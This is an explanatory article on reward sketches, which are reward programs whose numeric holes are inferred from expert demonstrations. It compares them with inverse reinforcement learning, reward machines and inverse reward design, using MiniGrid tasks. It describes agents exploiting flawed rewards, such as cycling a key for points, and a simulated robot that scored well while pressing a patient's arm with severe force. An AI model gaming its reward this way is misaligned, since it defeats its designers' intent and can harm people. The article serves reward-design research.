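# Reward sketches: reward programs with open parameters inferred from demonstrations

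## What a reward sketch is and the ideas behind it

A reward sketch is a reward function for reinforcement learning, written as a program with some values left open. Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error to increase the score it receives from the reward function. In a sketch, the designer specifies which events are rewarded or penalized, but not by how much. An inference procedure then works out the missing amounts from recordings of an expert doing the task.

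A small example is Door-Key, a task from the MiniGrid family of grid worlds. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door in a wall and walk to a goal tile on the other side. A sketch for it fits in five lines:

```
agent reaches the goal                        -> ?1
agent unlocks the door                        -> ?2
agent closes the door                         -> ?3
agent picks up the key                        -> ?4
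agent drops the key before unlocking the door -> ?5
```

Each line pairs an event with a reward, and every other step gets a reward of 0. The symbols ?1 to ?5 are holes. A hole assignment is a set of five numbers, one for each hole, and putting them into the sketch gives an ordinary reward function, called the completed reward. These five lines are a trimmed version of the program that Zhou and Li (2021) used to introduce the idea in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*. The rewards in their full program also depend on earlier steps in the episode. For instance, the program stops penalizing the agent for closing the door once the accumulated penalties would exceed the reward for unlocking it.

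Designers can easily list the events to reward or penalize, but they can also easily get the amounts wrong. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, 0.5 for unlocking the door and 0.5 for picking up the key, with a penalty of 0.1 for dropping the key. Finishing the task then earns 2.0. Picking up the key and dropping it earns 0.4 each time, so an agent can earn 2.4 by doing this six times without going near the door. Zhou and Li use this loop to show why designers should not fill a sketch's holes arbitrarily.

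"Reward sketching" is a different technique with a similar name, described by Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019). People draw a curve over a video of a robot to mark its progress, and a neural network learns a reward from how the curves rank the moments within each video. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) also uses "reward sketches" in this sense, without a program or holes to fill.

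### Agents, rewards and demonstrations

At each time step the agent is in some state s, chooses an action a, and lands in a new state with a probability that depends on both. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The sequence of states and actions in one episode is a trajectory, written τ. The reward function attaches a number to each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers, usually with a discount:

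G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. None of the numbers come from nature. Even when an agent acts in the physical world, as Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out, somebody has to program the reward.

Door-Key's default reward is sparse, since the agent receives it only on reaching the goal tile. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so it must find the key, open the door and reach the goal by chance before it receives a reward that distinguishes one action from another. A dense reward gives some signal at nearly every step, such as the remaining distance. The Door-Key sketch falls between the two. It gives rewards on few steps relative to the number of states in the grid, but it does signal when the agent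 has completed a stage.

A demonstration is a trajectory that records what an expert saw and did while doing the task. It contains no rewards, so any method that learns a reward from demonstrations has to infer which rewards would have justified the expert's behaviour.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

That backward reasoning is called inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and the size of that set has been a problem for the field ever since. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is equally good under that reward.

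Early methods kept the problem manageable by assuming that the reward had a simple form. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features. Their example was driving, where people trade off several wishes without being able to say how much weight each one gets. If f(s) lists the features of a state and w the weights, the reward is w·f(s), and the undiscounted return of a trajectory is w·f(τ), where f(τ) adds up the features along the way. If the agent's average feature totals equal the expert's, their average returns are also equal for any w. The agent can therefore do as well as the expert without anyone identifying the weights, which is enough for imitation but not for a designer who wants the reward itself.

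The five-line sketch above is a reward of this kind, with counts of five events as its features and the holes as its weights. A sketch is no longer of this kind when a hole appears inside a condition, as in Zhou and Li's rule about closing the door, where ?2 and ?3 together decide whether a penalty applies. The return is then no longer linear in the holes, so methods built for weighted sums do not apply directly.

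Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the weighted sum and changed what it means for a reward to explain a demonstration. Matching feature totals leaves many distributions over trajectories possible. They chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that expresses no preference beyond what the matching requires. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

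P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the return and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with equal returns are equally likely. One extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, and two extra units about 7.4 times. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply in the probabilities of the environment's transitions. This is an approximation, which they justify by assuming that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

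Learning now means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood is the expert's average feature totals minus the totals the model predicts. In Door-Key, if experts unlock the door once per episode and the current weights predict 0.3 unlockings, the reward for unlocking goes up. The all-zero reward now scores poorly because it spreads probability evenly over every trajectory, leaving very little for the few that experts produce. An expert's clumsy detour does little harm, because a lower return makes a trajectory less likely but not impossible.

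Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described routes by 22 features such as road type and turns. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route. The best competing IRL model reached 77.7%, so the gain over other learned rewards was small. The model also added a probability for every route, which later work on reward sketches relies on. Zhou and Li keep the exponential form but replace the weighted sum with the program's total reward.

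Both forms still depend on features chosen by hand. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, warned that if no reward in the permitted family explains the expert well, a policy recovered through that family will not behave like the expert. A sketch defines such a family, so it carries the same risk. They also objected to the amount of computation many IRL algorithms need, since these run a whole round of reinforcement learning each time they adjust the reward. Their method, GAIL, trains two models against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's, and the agent learns to act so that the discriminator fails. This produces a policy without learning a reward function.

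The discriminator cannot serve as a reward afterwards. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that once training has succeeded it outputs 0.5 for everything, because agent and expert have become indistinguishable. Their own method, AIRL, gets round this by building the discriminator out of a reward-like function f, which is a neural network:

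D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The agent is therefore in effect maximising f plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. When D settles at 0.5, f equals log π(a|s) for the expert's policy rather than becoming flat.

Even unlimited expert demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step from s to s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from demonstrations of optimal behaviour whether the extra term is there. Researchers call such a term shaping. A reward with unwanted shaping may lead to the wrong actions when the environment's dynamics change. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward part g and a shaping part of this form, and keep only g. They prove that g recovers the true reward up to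 a constant if the environment is deterministic and both g and the true reward depend on the state alone. AIRL is still in use. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes it in nearly the same terms and lists the amount of computation it needs as its drawback.

A neural reward doesn't require anyone to choose features, but it is hard to read. Zhou and Li also object that designers have no good way to impose a condition on such a reward. In a sketch, a designer can require that picking up the key and dropping it again earns no net reward by writing ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0, where ?4 and ?5 are the rewards for the two actions, whereas a neural network has no particular weight that represents either reward.

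### Program sketching and programming by example

The word "sketch" and the notation for holes come from research on program synthesis, the automatic writing of code. Armando Solar-Lezama developed sketching in his 2008 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, building on earlier work by his group. In Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues' *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, a programmer writes a partial implementation and a separate specification, and a synthesiser completes the implementation so that it satisfies the specification.

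Solar-Lezama gives a small example in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*. A function computes t = x * ??, and an assertion requires t to equal x + x. The synthesiser must replace ?? with a constant that makes the assertion hold for every input within a set bound. It starts with one random input, finds a constant that works for it, and passes the resulting candidate to a checker. If the first input is x = 0, any constant works, so the synthesiser might propose 5. The checker finds that this fails for x = 1, and the synthesiser then looks for a constant that works for both inputs, which must be 2. Holes in this language can only be integers or true-or-false values, but a hole in the condition of an if-statement can choose between whole blocks of code, so the same search can determine how an algorithm works as well as what numbers it uses.

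In programming by example, the user replaces the specification with sample inputs and the outputs they should produce, and the synthesiser looks for a program that agrees with all of them. For the doubling function, the single pair "3 gives 6" would be enough to determine what goes in the hole.

Zhou and Li say their method for filling a reward sketch from demonstrations is similar in spirit, but a demonstration is an input to the reward program, not an output. The program takes a trajectory and returns a list of rewards, one per step. The expert supplies the trajectory but not the rewards, so the method links the two by assuming that the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, or close to it, under some completion of the sketch.

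If an expert fetches the key, opens the door and walks to the goal, a completed reward that assigns 0.1, 0.3 and 1 to those events makes this good behaviour, and so does one that assigns 0.1, 0.3 and 10. The two programs return different lists for the same trajectory, but the demonstration is consistent with both. In program synthesis, the input-output pair "3 gives 6" is enough to rule out the constant 5. Judging a hole assignment in a reward sketch instead requires working out what an agent trained on it would do and whether that resembles what the expert did. IRL addresses the same question, so the inference methods for sketches borrow a discriminator and the exponential trajectory model from it and have little use for a synthesiser's checker.

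### Reward machines

People had written rewards as structured, readable objects before 2021. Toro Icarte and colleagues had developed the reward machine, a reward function in the form of a finite-state automaton. It moves between internal states when certain events occur and gives rewards as it does so. A separate labelling function detects these events in the raw states and actions, much as an event detector does in a sketch.

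Their running example is an agent that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the agent picks up coffee. Reaching the office gives no reward in the first state, but in the second it gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward. The internal state acts as memory, recording whether the agent has fetched coffee. A reward that depended only on the agent's position could not make this distinction. Because the memory is finite, a reward machine cannot keep an unlimited count of how often something has happened. *RM-VLM* (2026) still uses essentially the same definition for machines that it generates from task descriptions in ordinary language.

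In a standard reward machine, the designer fills in every number. Zhou and Li showed in 2021 that a sketch can represent such a machine if it stores the machine's state in an extra variable and leaves the reward for each transition as a hole. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, Zhou and Li (2022) worked on the automaton directly. They let both the rewards and the guards (the conditions that decide whether a transition applies) be functions of the whole trajectory, with holes in them. A guard can then depend on how many doors the agent opened before it found the key. They call the result a symbolic reward machine, and they credit their 2021 paper with being the first to express reward functions as programs.

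Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, have since used the same name for a different machine, whose guards are formulas over the current environment state, with no labelling function. They criticise Zhou and Li's version on two grounds. First, they argue that if a reward may depend on the entire trajectory, the machine's internal states are in theory unnecessary. This is correct, so drawing the reward as an automaton is largely a choice of presentation. Second, the user has to write the states and transitions by hand for every environment and task, whereas Krug and Neider's algorithm can learn them. It revises the machine until its rewards equal those the environment already gives, so it recovers the structure of an existing reward. The designer of a sketch, however, usually starts with a default reward too sparse to train on efficiently and wants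 a better one.

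## Choosing between a hand-tuned reward, inverse reinforcement learning and a sketch

A designer whose default reward is too sparse has three main ways to get a better one. They can write a complete reward and adjust its numbers by hand, infer a reward from demonstrations with IRL, or write a sketch and infer only the values of its holes from demonstrations. The table lists what the designer and the demonstrations supply in each case. It includes the two common forms of IRL, where the reward is either a weighted sum of features or a neural network.

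| | Hand-tuned reward | Inverse reinforcement learning | Reward sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Designer lists them | Weighted sum: designer writes features. Network: nobody names any | Designer lists them |
| Order of stages | Designer writes it into conditions | Weighted sum: only if a feature records it. Network: must come from the demonstrations | Designer writes it into conditions |
| Functional form | Designer's choice, usually a weighted sum | A weighted sum, or a network architecture | Designer's choice of program |
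| Numbers | Designer, by trial and error | Demonstrations | Demonstrations, within the designer's constraints |
| Free parameters for inference | None | One per feature (22 in the taxi study), or every weight in the network | One per hole (five for Door-Key, eight for KeyCorridor) |
| Open to inspection afterwards | The whole reward | Weighted sum: the weight of each feature. Network: only its outputs | The whole program, including the inferred numbers |
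| If the designer is wrong | The agent maximises the mistaken reward | Weighted sum: without a needed feature, no weights explain the expert. Network: fewer choices to get wrong, but no readable result to check | Demonstrations can correct a bad guess at a number, but not a missing event or a wrong condition |

In the first three rows, a hand-tuned reward and a sketch require the same things from the designer. With a sketch, the numbers are inferred from demonstrations instead of set by hand, so the case for using one depends first on how well people set numbers themselves.

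### How well people set the numbers

Most people design rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same practice in research on self-driving cars. It gives replies from the researchers behind eight papers, all of whom had written a linear reward and then changed its weights or features until the agent behaved acceptably.

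Booth and colleagues also watched 30 practitioners design a reward by hand. The task was Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. The practitioners chose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of them produced a reward whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they wanted. 68% overfitted the reward to their own choice of algorithm or settings, so that it performed better than some alternative under those settings but worse than the same alternative across a wider range.

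The practitioners tended to score each situation relative to the others, but the algorithm adds the scores up. Suppose the reward is −1 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, 0.9 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 1 whenever it has just eaten. This ranks the situations sensibly, but the agent earns more reward by staying hungry. If it stands at the water and keeps drinking, it averages about 0.7 per step. If it travels between food and water, it averages at most about 0.6, because it spends part of every trip both hungry and thirsty.

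Hand-tuning becomes laborious when there are more numbers to set. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with the features already chosen. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, along with the return that their current weights gave to each clip. Five people had only this information, and agents trained on their final rewards reached the landing pad in 20% of test runs. The other six also saw a score between −1 and 1 for how closely their weights agreed with the expert's choices, and their agents succeeded in 63% of runs. With groups this small, the standard errors are about 20 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The amount of work is clearer, with people adjusting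 the weights an average of 50 times without the score and 44 times with it. They did not train an agent after each change, a step that would normally make every adjustment take much longer.

### When a sketch is only linear IRL

One objection to sketches is that they are nothing new. The designer picks some events and a learning method weights them using demonstrations, as Abbeel and Ng did with driving features in 2004.

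For the five-line Door-Key sketch, the objection is right. Let n₁(τ) to n₅(τ) be the number of times each of the five events happens in a trajectory. The undiscounted return is then

R(τ) = ?1·n₁(τ) + ?2·n₂(τ) + ?3·n₃(τ) + ?4·n₄(τ) + ?5·n₅(τ)

The counts do not depend on the holes, so maximum entropy IRL applies without modification, at least where actions have deterministic outcomes. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is then concave in the holes, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

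Memory alone does not change this. Detecting the fifth event, dropping the key *before unlocking the door*, requires looking back through the episode, but the condition contains no hole, so the count is still a fixed feature. Symbolic constraints such as ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 do not change it either, since a designer could impose the same inequality on the weights in linear IRL. In this case a sketch is a readable way to write down features and constraints.

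The objection fails when a hole sits inside a guard, as in the rule about closing the door in Zhou and Li's full program. Write u for ?2, the reward for unlocking, and p for the size of the penalty, so that ?3 = −p. The k-th closing costs p if kp ≤ u and nothing otherwise. An agent that closes the door n times therefore loses

p · min(n, ⌊u/p⌋)

where ⌊u/p⌋ is u/p rounded down to a whole number. The number of closings that count now depends on the holes themselves.

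Suppose the limit u on the total penalty is 0.5 and an agent closes the door five times. With p = 0.1, all five closings count and the agent loses 0.5. With p = 0.5, only the first counts, and the agent also loses 0.5. Halfway between, at p = 0.3, it loses only 0.3, because a second penalty would bring the total to 0.6, which is over the limit. The return is therefore not linear in p, since a linear return would make the loss 0.5 there too. A designer who raises p to 0.6 removes the penalty entirely, because even the first closing would exceed the limit.

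A weighted sum can still express the guard if it has a separate feature min(n, k) for every possible limit k. For any u and p, a weight of −p on the feature with k = ⌊u/p⌋ and 0 on all the others gives the right answer. But this replaces one hole with as many weights as there are possible limits, and the limit no longer has to depend on the unlocking reward. IRL could then learn combinations of weights that the designer's program rules out.

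The guard also causes problems for gradient-based learning. As u, which controls the limit, varies, the loss from door closings changes only in jumps. Its gradient with respect to u is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so it can't guide the search for u. Zhou and Li therefore sample candidate hole assignments instead of differentiating the program.

### Structure and numbers in KeyCorridor

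Guards like this one are worth the trouble only if they help an agent learn. Zhou and Li give some evidence in their 2022 paper, using KeyCorridor, a harder MiniGrid task. The agent has to search several rooms for a key, unlock the door to another room, and drop the key so that it can pick up a target object. They compared four rewards:

| Structure | Numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward machine | Set by hand | No success after 5 million steps |
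| Symbolic reward machine | The same values | Better |
| Symbolic reward machine | Two values changed by hand | Better again |
| Symbolic reward machine | Inferred from demonstrations | Best |

The first set of values was 1 for the target, 0.5 for unlocking the door, 0.1 for opening a door and for dropping the key, and −0.1 for closing a door and for picking up the key again after unlocking. The other two holes were 0. The symbolic machine added counters of past events and guards that used those counters.

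Only the structure changes between the first and second rows, so the improvement must come from the counters and guards. Between the second and fourth rows, only the numbers change. Structure and numbers therefore both matter in this task. However, Zhou and Li did not run the plain machine with inferred values, so the simpler structure might also have worked with better numbers.

The two hand-made changes were to raise ?2 from 0 to 0.1 and to lower ?6 from 0.1 to 0. The appendix lists ?2 as the reward for first picking up the key, but it also appears in a guard there. Opening a door before finding the key earns ?5 only while

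k · (?5 − ?8) < ?2

where k is the number of doors opened so far and ?8 is the penalty for closing one. With the original values this reads 0.2k < 0, which is never true. If the experiment used this guard, then opening doors earned nothing during the search for the key, even though ?5 was 0.1. Part of the first improvement may simply have come from withholding a reward that the plain machine gave for every door. Raising ?2 to 0.1 then did two things, since it rewarded finding the key and left room to reward at most one opened door. The effect of changing ?6 is harder to interpret. The main text seems to use it for dropping the key after unlocking the door, and the appendix for dropping it before.

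Zhou and Li also tested the structure without inferred values by filling the holes with random values that satisfied the symbolic constraints and training agents in larger versions of the tasks. In Door-Key, three such rewards all beat the default reward but did much worse than the reward with inferred values. In KeyCorridor, agents trained with random values learned nothing. A good structure can therefore make up for poorly chosen values in an easy task but not in a harder one.

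This evidence doesn't show that inference beats careful tuning. The hand-set rewards in the comparison were a first guess and one revision, whereas the participants in Lunar Lander made around 50 adjustments each. Tuning within a fixed structure also has limits. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared methods in which a language model writes reward code and revises it after seeing how trained agents behave. Extra rounds of revision brought diminishing gains, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjusted their coefficients.

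### Inverse reward design

A fourth option is to treat a hand-written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted, even if the reward is wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls the hand-written reward the proxy. Its method infers the true reward the designer had in mind from the proxy and the environment the proxy was meant for, rather than from behaviour as IRL does. The method is usually abbreviated IRD, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses the same abbreviation for the loop of writing, training and revising.

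The central assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. Let w̃ be the weights of the proxy and w the true weights. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of an agent that follows the proxy in the training environment. The probability that a designer who wants w writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

where a higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this around:

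P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior belief about the true weights, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling a limited number of proxies or by using the normalising term from maximum entropy IRL. The second approximation is equivalent to running the proxy in the training environment, treating the result as β expert demonstrations, and applying IRL to them.

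The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and the training map has none, so the robot's lava total in training is zero whichever proxy the designer writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both w·φ̃ and Z(w), and seeing the proxy leaves the prior belief about that weight unchanged. Even if the proxy gives lava a weight of 0, inverse reward design does not treat that as evidence that lava is harmless.

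The robot then plans cautiously by choosing the route that does best under the worst weights in a sample from the posterior. In tests on maps with 5% lava, it reliably avoided the lava when its features identified each type of terrain directly. It also did so without a lava feature, using 50 noisy measurements per square, provided the proxy was a linear function of those measurements. Every method did worse when the proxy relied on a terrain classifier, which had not been trained on lava and could label it as the target.

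The same caution that keeps the robot away from lava would also keep it away from an unexpected pot of gold. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that contains something close to the true one, and the experiments used only linear rewards. It assumes that designers are unlikely to write a proxy that leads to bad behaviour in its own training environment, yet more than half of the practitioners who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty chose one whose optimal policy was wrong in that environment. Booth and colleagues still see their results as support for the underlying idea, because the experts' rewards were better read as clues to what they wanted than as specifications.

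Later work relaxed some of these demands. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment, instead of one that must work in all of them, and infers a single true reward from all the proxies. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) handles two proxies that may conflict. It generates behaviour from a random mixture of the two, applies IRL to the result, and guarantees that the agent does no worse than if it had picked one of the proxies at random.

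*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards be feasible, so those rewards need not be linear. In principle, they could be the completed versions of a sketch. The designer would make a first attempt at filling the holes by hand, and the method would then infer a distribution over hole assignments without any demonstrations. All of these papers predate Zhou and Li's sketches, so none of them tests this combination.

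### Which approach suits which task

A designer should first check whether the default reward is too sparse to learn from. Learning algorithms can often solve Hungry Thirsty from its sparse reward alone, and a denser reward then mainly adds opportunities for error.

If it is too sparse, the next question is whether a program can detect the relevant events reliably, since hand-tuned rewards and sketches both depend on this. Detection is easy in MiniGrid, where the simulator's state includes whether a door is open, and much harder with camera images or raw sensor readings. Krug and Neider note that a function for labelling events has to be general enough to support many tasks and specific enough for each one, so somebody has to keep extending it. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, call specifying a reward machine and its labels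 by hand "daunting". Detection errors carry over into the reward, as with the lava that looked like a target. A neural reward is the better choice when detectors are poor and demonstrations are plentiful.

A sketch has the advantage when demonstrations are few, because it leaves only a handful of numbers to infer. Zhou and Li's method trained successful agents in Door-Key and KeyCorridor from a single demonstration. Without any demonstrations, the designer cannot use IRL or complete a sketch in the usual way. The designer must then tune the reward by hand, preferably with feedback of the kind that helped in Lunar Lander, or write a proxy reward and apply inverse reward design. Inverse reward design makes most sense when the agent will later meet conditions the designer did not foresee. A sketch does not protect against such conditions, because any event the designer left out earns 0.

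Some designers need to inspect the reward before using it, for instance to confirm that no loop of actions yields a net gain in reward. That favours a sketch, a hand-tuned reward or linear IRL over a neural network. But people may still miss the flaws in a reward they can read. The practitioners in Hungry Thirsty could see all four numbers in their rewards, and most still got the task wrong.

A sketch is least suited to preferences that are hard to put into words, because each hole must be attached to a named event. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated robot scored well on the hand-written reward for scratching a patient's itch, but once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A designer who thinks of excessive force can add an event for it, but driving style or good manners would need a long list of events. People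 can compare examples of such behaviour more easily than they can write rules for it. Muslimani and colleagues trained neural rewards on these comparisons in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, and the resulting agents drove in recognisably different styles.

Designers can also write down the part of a task that is easy to name and learn the rest. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) combines a simple task reward with a learned reward for how an agent should generally behave in its environment. With demonstrations of only one task, IRL produced an agent that behaved well, but a new agent trained on the learned reward did not pick up the same behaviour. Learning from several tasks at once solved this problem, so the approach suits designers who have demonstrations of more than one task in the same environment.

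## Writing the sketch and limiting its holes

The designer of a reward sketch writes a program with holes and the conditions those holes must satisfy. Zhou and Li formally defined both in 2021.

### Formal definition

They describe a reward design problem by four items:

- e, the sketch
- ?ₑ, the holes of the sketch, numbered in the order in which they appear
- H, the assignment space, which contains every hole assignment under consideration
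- c, the symbolic constraint

A solution is any completed reward e[h/?ₑ], the sketch e with its holes filled by the values in h, where h belongs to H and satisfies the constraint c. In Zhou and Li's experiments every hole is a real number, so H for Door-Key contains every list of five real numbers, and only c restricts the values.

The grammar is small. A sketch is either a single term or a function applied to smaller sketches, and a term is a constant, a hole or the trajectory. The functions come from a library that the designer writes for the task, which has to include the arithmetic, the conditions and the event detectors. For example, the expression

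?3 · count(close_door, traj) + ?2

applies counting, multiplication and addition to two holes, the trajectory and the name of an event.

Designers can run a sketch on a trajectory before filling its holes, which produces an expression with the holes as unknowns. For a trajectory with three closings, the expression above becomes 3·?3 + ?2. Searching a trajectory for events takes much longer than evaluating the expression, so Zhou and Li search each trajectory once and then try many hole assignments in the resulting expression.

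The symbolic constraint combines yes-or-no conditions on the hole values using "and", "or" and "not". A condition scores 1 if it holds and −1 if it fails. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. An assignment of hole values is acceptable if the final score is at least 0. The published sketches need only linear inequalities joined by "and".

Satisfying the constraint doesn't make a reward useful. Zhou and Li illustrate this with a task with a start A, a finish B and an event C that can happen on the way. Suppose an agent at A reaches B directly with probability 0.05 and reaches C with probability 0.5, and an agent at C reaches B with probability 0.05. The route through C then succeeds with probability 0.025, half as often as the direct one. But a reward for reaching C arrives ten times as often as a direct success, so an agent may spend many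 episodes on the worse route. If the designer rewards only B, the agent seldom receives any signal. Either reward can satisfy the constraints, and a designer rarely knows these probabilities in advance, so the sketch still needs demonstrations.

### The Door-Key program line by line

In plainer notation, Zhou and Li's full sketch for Door-Key looks like this:

```
 1  reward(traj):
 2    if traj is empty: return an empty list
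 3    match event(last step of traj):
 4      reach_goal  -> r = ?1
 5      unlock_door -> r = ?2
 6      close_door  -> r = 0 if ?3 * count(close_door, traj) + ?2 < 0, else ?3
 7      pick_up_key -> r = 0 if count(unlock_door, traj) > 0, else ?4
 8      drop_key    -> r = 0 if count(unlock_door, traj) > 0, else ?5
 9      other       -> r = 0
10    return reward(traj without its last step), followed by r
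```

Line 10 runs the program again on the trajectory without its last step and adds r to the end of the resulting list, so a trajectory of 50 steps produces 50 rewards. Each reward depends only on the steps up to that point, so the agent can receive it as soon as it has acted.

Line 3 calls the event detector, which takes the last state and action and returns the name of one event. One name is enough in MiniGrid because the agent does one thing per step. In a task where two events can happen at once, the designer would have to either decide which takes precedence or add their rewards.

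Lines 4 and 5 don't need to check what happened earlier. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and a MiniGrid door stays unlocked once the agent has used the key, so each event happens at most once.

Line 6 is the rule about closing the door, and its count includes the closing that just happened. Zhou and Li limited the total penalty because an agent early in training opens and closes the door more or less at random. If every closing brought a large penalty, the agent might learn to avoid the door permanently.

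Lines 7 and 8 check whether the agent has already unlocked the door. Once it has, the key is no longer useful, so picking it up or dropping it earns 0. Without the check in line 8, an agent that put the key down after walking through the door would lose reward for something harmless.

### Closing the reward loop

The earlier example of a reward loop used 1 for the goal, 0.5 for unlocking, 0.5 for picking up the key and −0.1 for dropping it. Without discounting, the agent's options compare as follows:

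| Behaviour | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key, unlock the door, reach the goal | 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 | 2.0 |
| Pick up the key, then drop it and pick it up again four times | 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Do the same, then unlock the door and reach the goal | 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 + 1.5 | 3.6 |

The agent's best plan is to keep dropping and picking up the key until it has just enough time left to walk to the goal, and then walk there.

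Ordinary discounting does not help. Zhou and Li trained with a discount factor of 0.99. If a drop takes one step and a pick-up the next, an agent that holds the key and cycles through a very long episode collects about

(−0.1 + 0.99 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 19.8

while unlocking the door and reaching the goal are worth at most 1.5 together.

The constraint ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 removes the loop. After k cycles the agent has earned ?4 + k(?4 + ?5) from handling the key, which is never more than the ?4 it earned for the first pick-up. If the reward for picking up the key is 0.5, the penalty for dropping it must be at least 0.5. Discounting makes each cycle slightly worse, because the penalty comes one step before the reward.

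A designer could also prevent the loop in the program by giving ?4 only for the first pick-up. An agent that dropped the key by accident would then get no immediate reward for picking it up again. The constraint keeps that reward but offsets it with a penalty for dropping the key.

### Symbolic reward machines

The symbolic reward machine, which Zhou and Li introduced in 2022, has these parts:

- a set of internal states, including one initial state and one or more accepting states that mark the end of the task
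- guards, which are true-or-false functions of the trajectory so far
- reward terms, which are functions that turn the trajectory so far into a number
- transitions, each made up of a state, a guard, a reward term and a next state

At every step, the machine checks the guards on the transitions out of its current state. If one is true, the agent receives the value of that transition's reward term and the machine moves to the next state. If none is true, the machine stays where it is and the agent receives a fixed reward, normally 0. The designer must write the guards so that no two are true at once. Holes can appear in guards and reward terms, but the states and the connections between them are fixed. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which guards test only current events and every reward term is a constant.

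Zhou and Li's machine for Door-Key has the internal states "before unlocking" and "after unlocking". With an end state added, five transitions are enough for the five holes. In the table, n is the number of times the agent has closed the door, including the current one.

| State | Guard | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlocking | Agent picks up the key | ?4 | Before unlocking |
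| Before unlocking | Agent drops the key | ?5 | Before unlocking |
| Before unlocking | Agent unlocks the door | ?2 | After unlocking |
| After unlocking | Agent closes the door, and n·?3 + ?2 > 0 | ?3 | After unlocking |
| After unlocking | Agent reaches the goal | ?1 | End |

The internal state replaces the searches for an earlier unlocking in lines 7 and 8 of the program. The limit on closing penalties still needs a counter. An ordinary reward machine could enforce the limit only with a separate state for each penalised closing, and the number of states would be unknown until the holes had values.

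Zhou and Li's guard for the machine applies the penalty only when the sum is above 0, while line 6 of the program also applies it when the sum is exactly 0. With 0.5 for unlocking and −0.1 for closing, the fifth closing earns −0.1 under the program and 0 under the machine. This difference matters only for round numbers set by hand, since inferred values will almost never add up to exactly 0.

Zhou and Li base the transitions on facts about the order of events, which they write in first-order logic. To reach the goal, the agent must first unlock the door, and to unlock the door, it must first pick up the key. If it drops the key before unlocking the door, it must pick the key up again.

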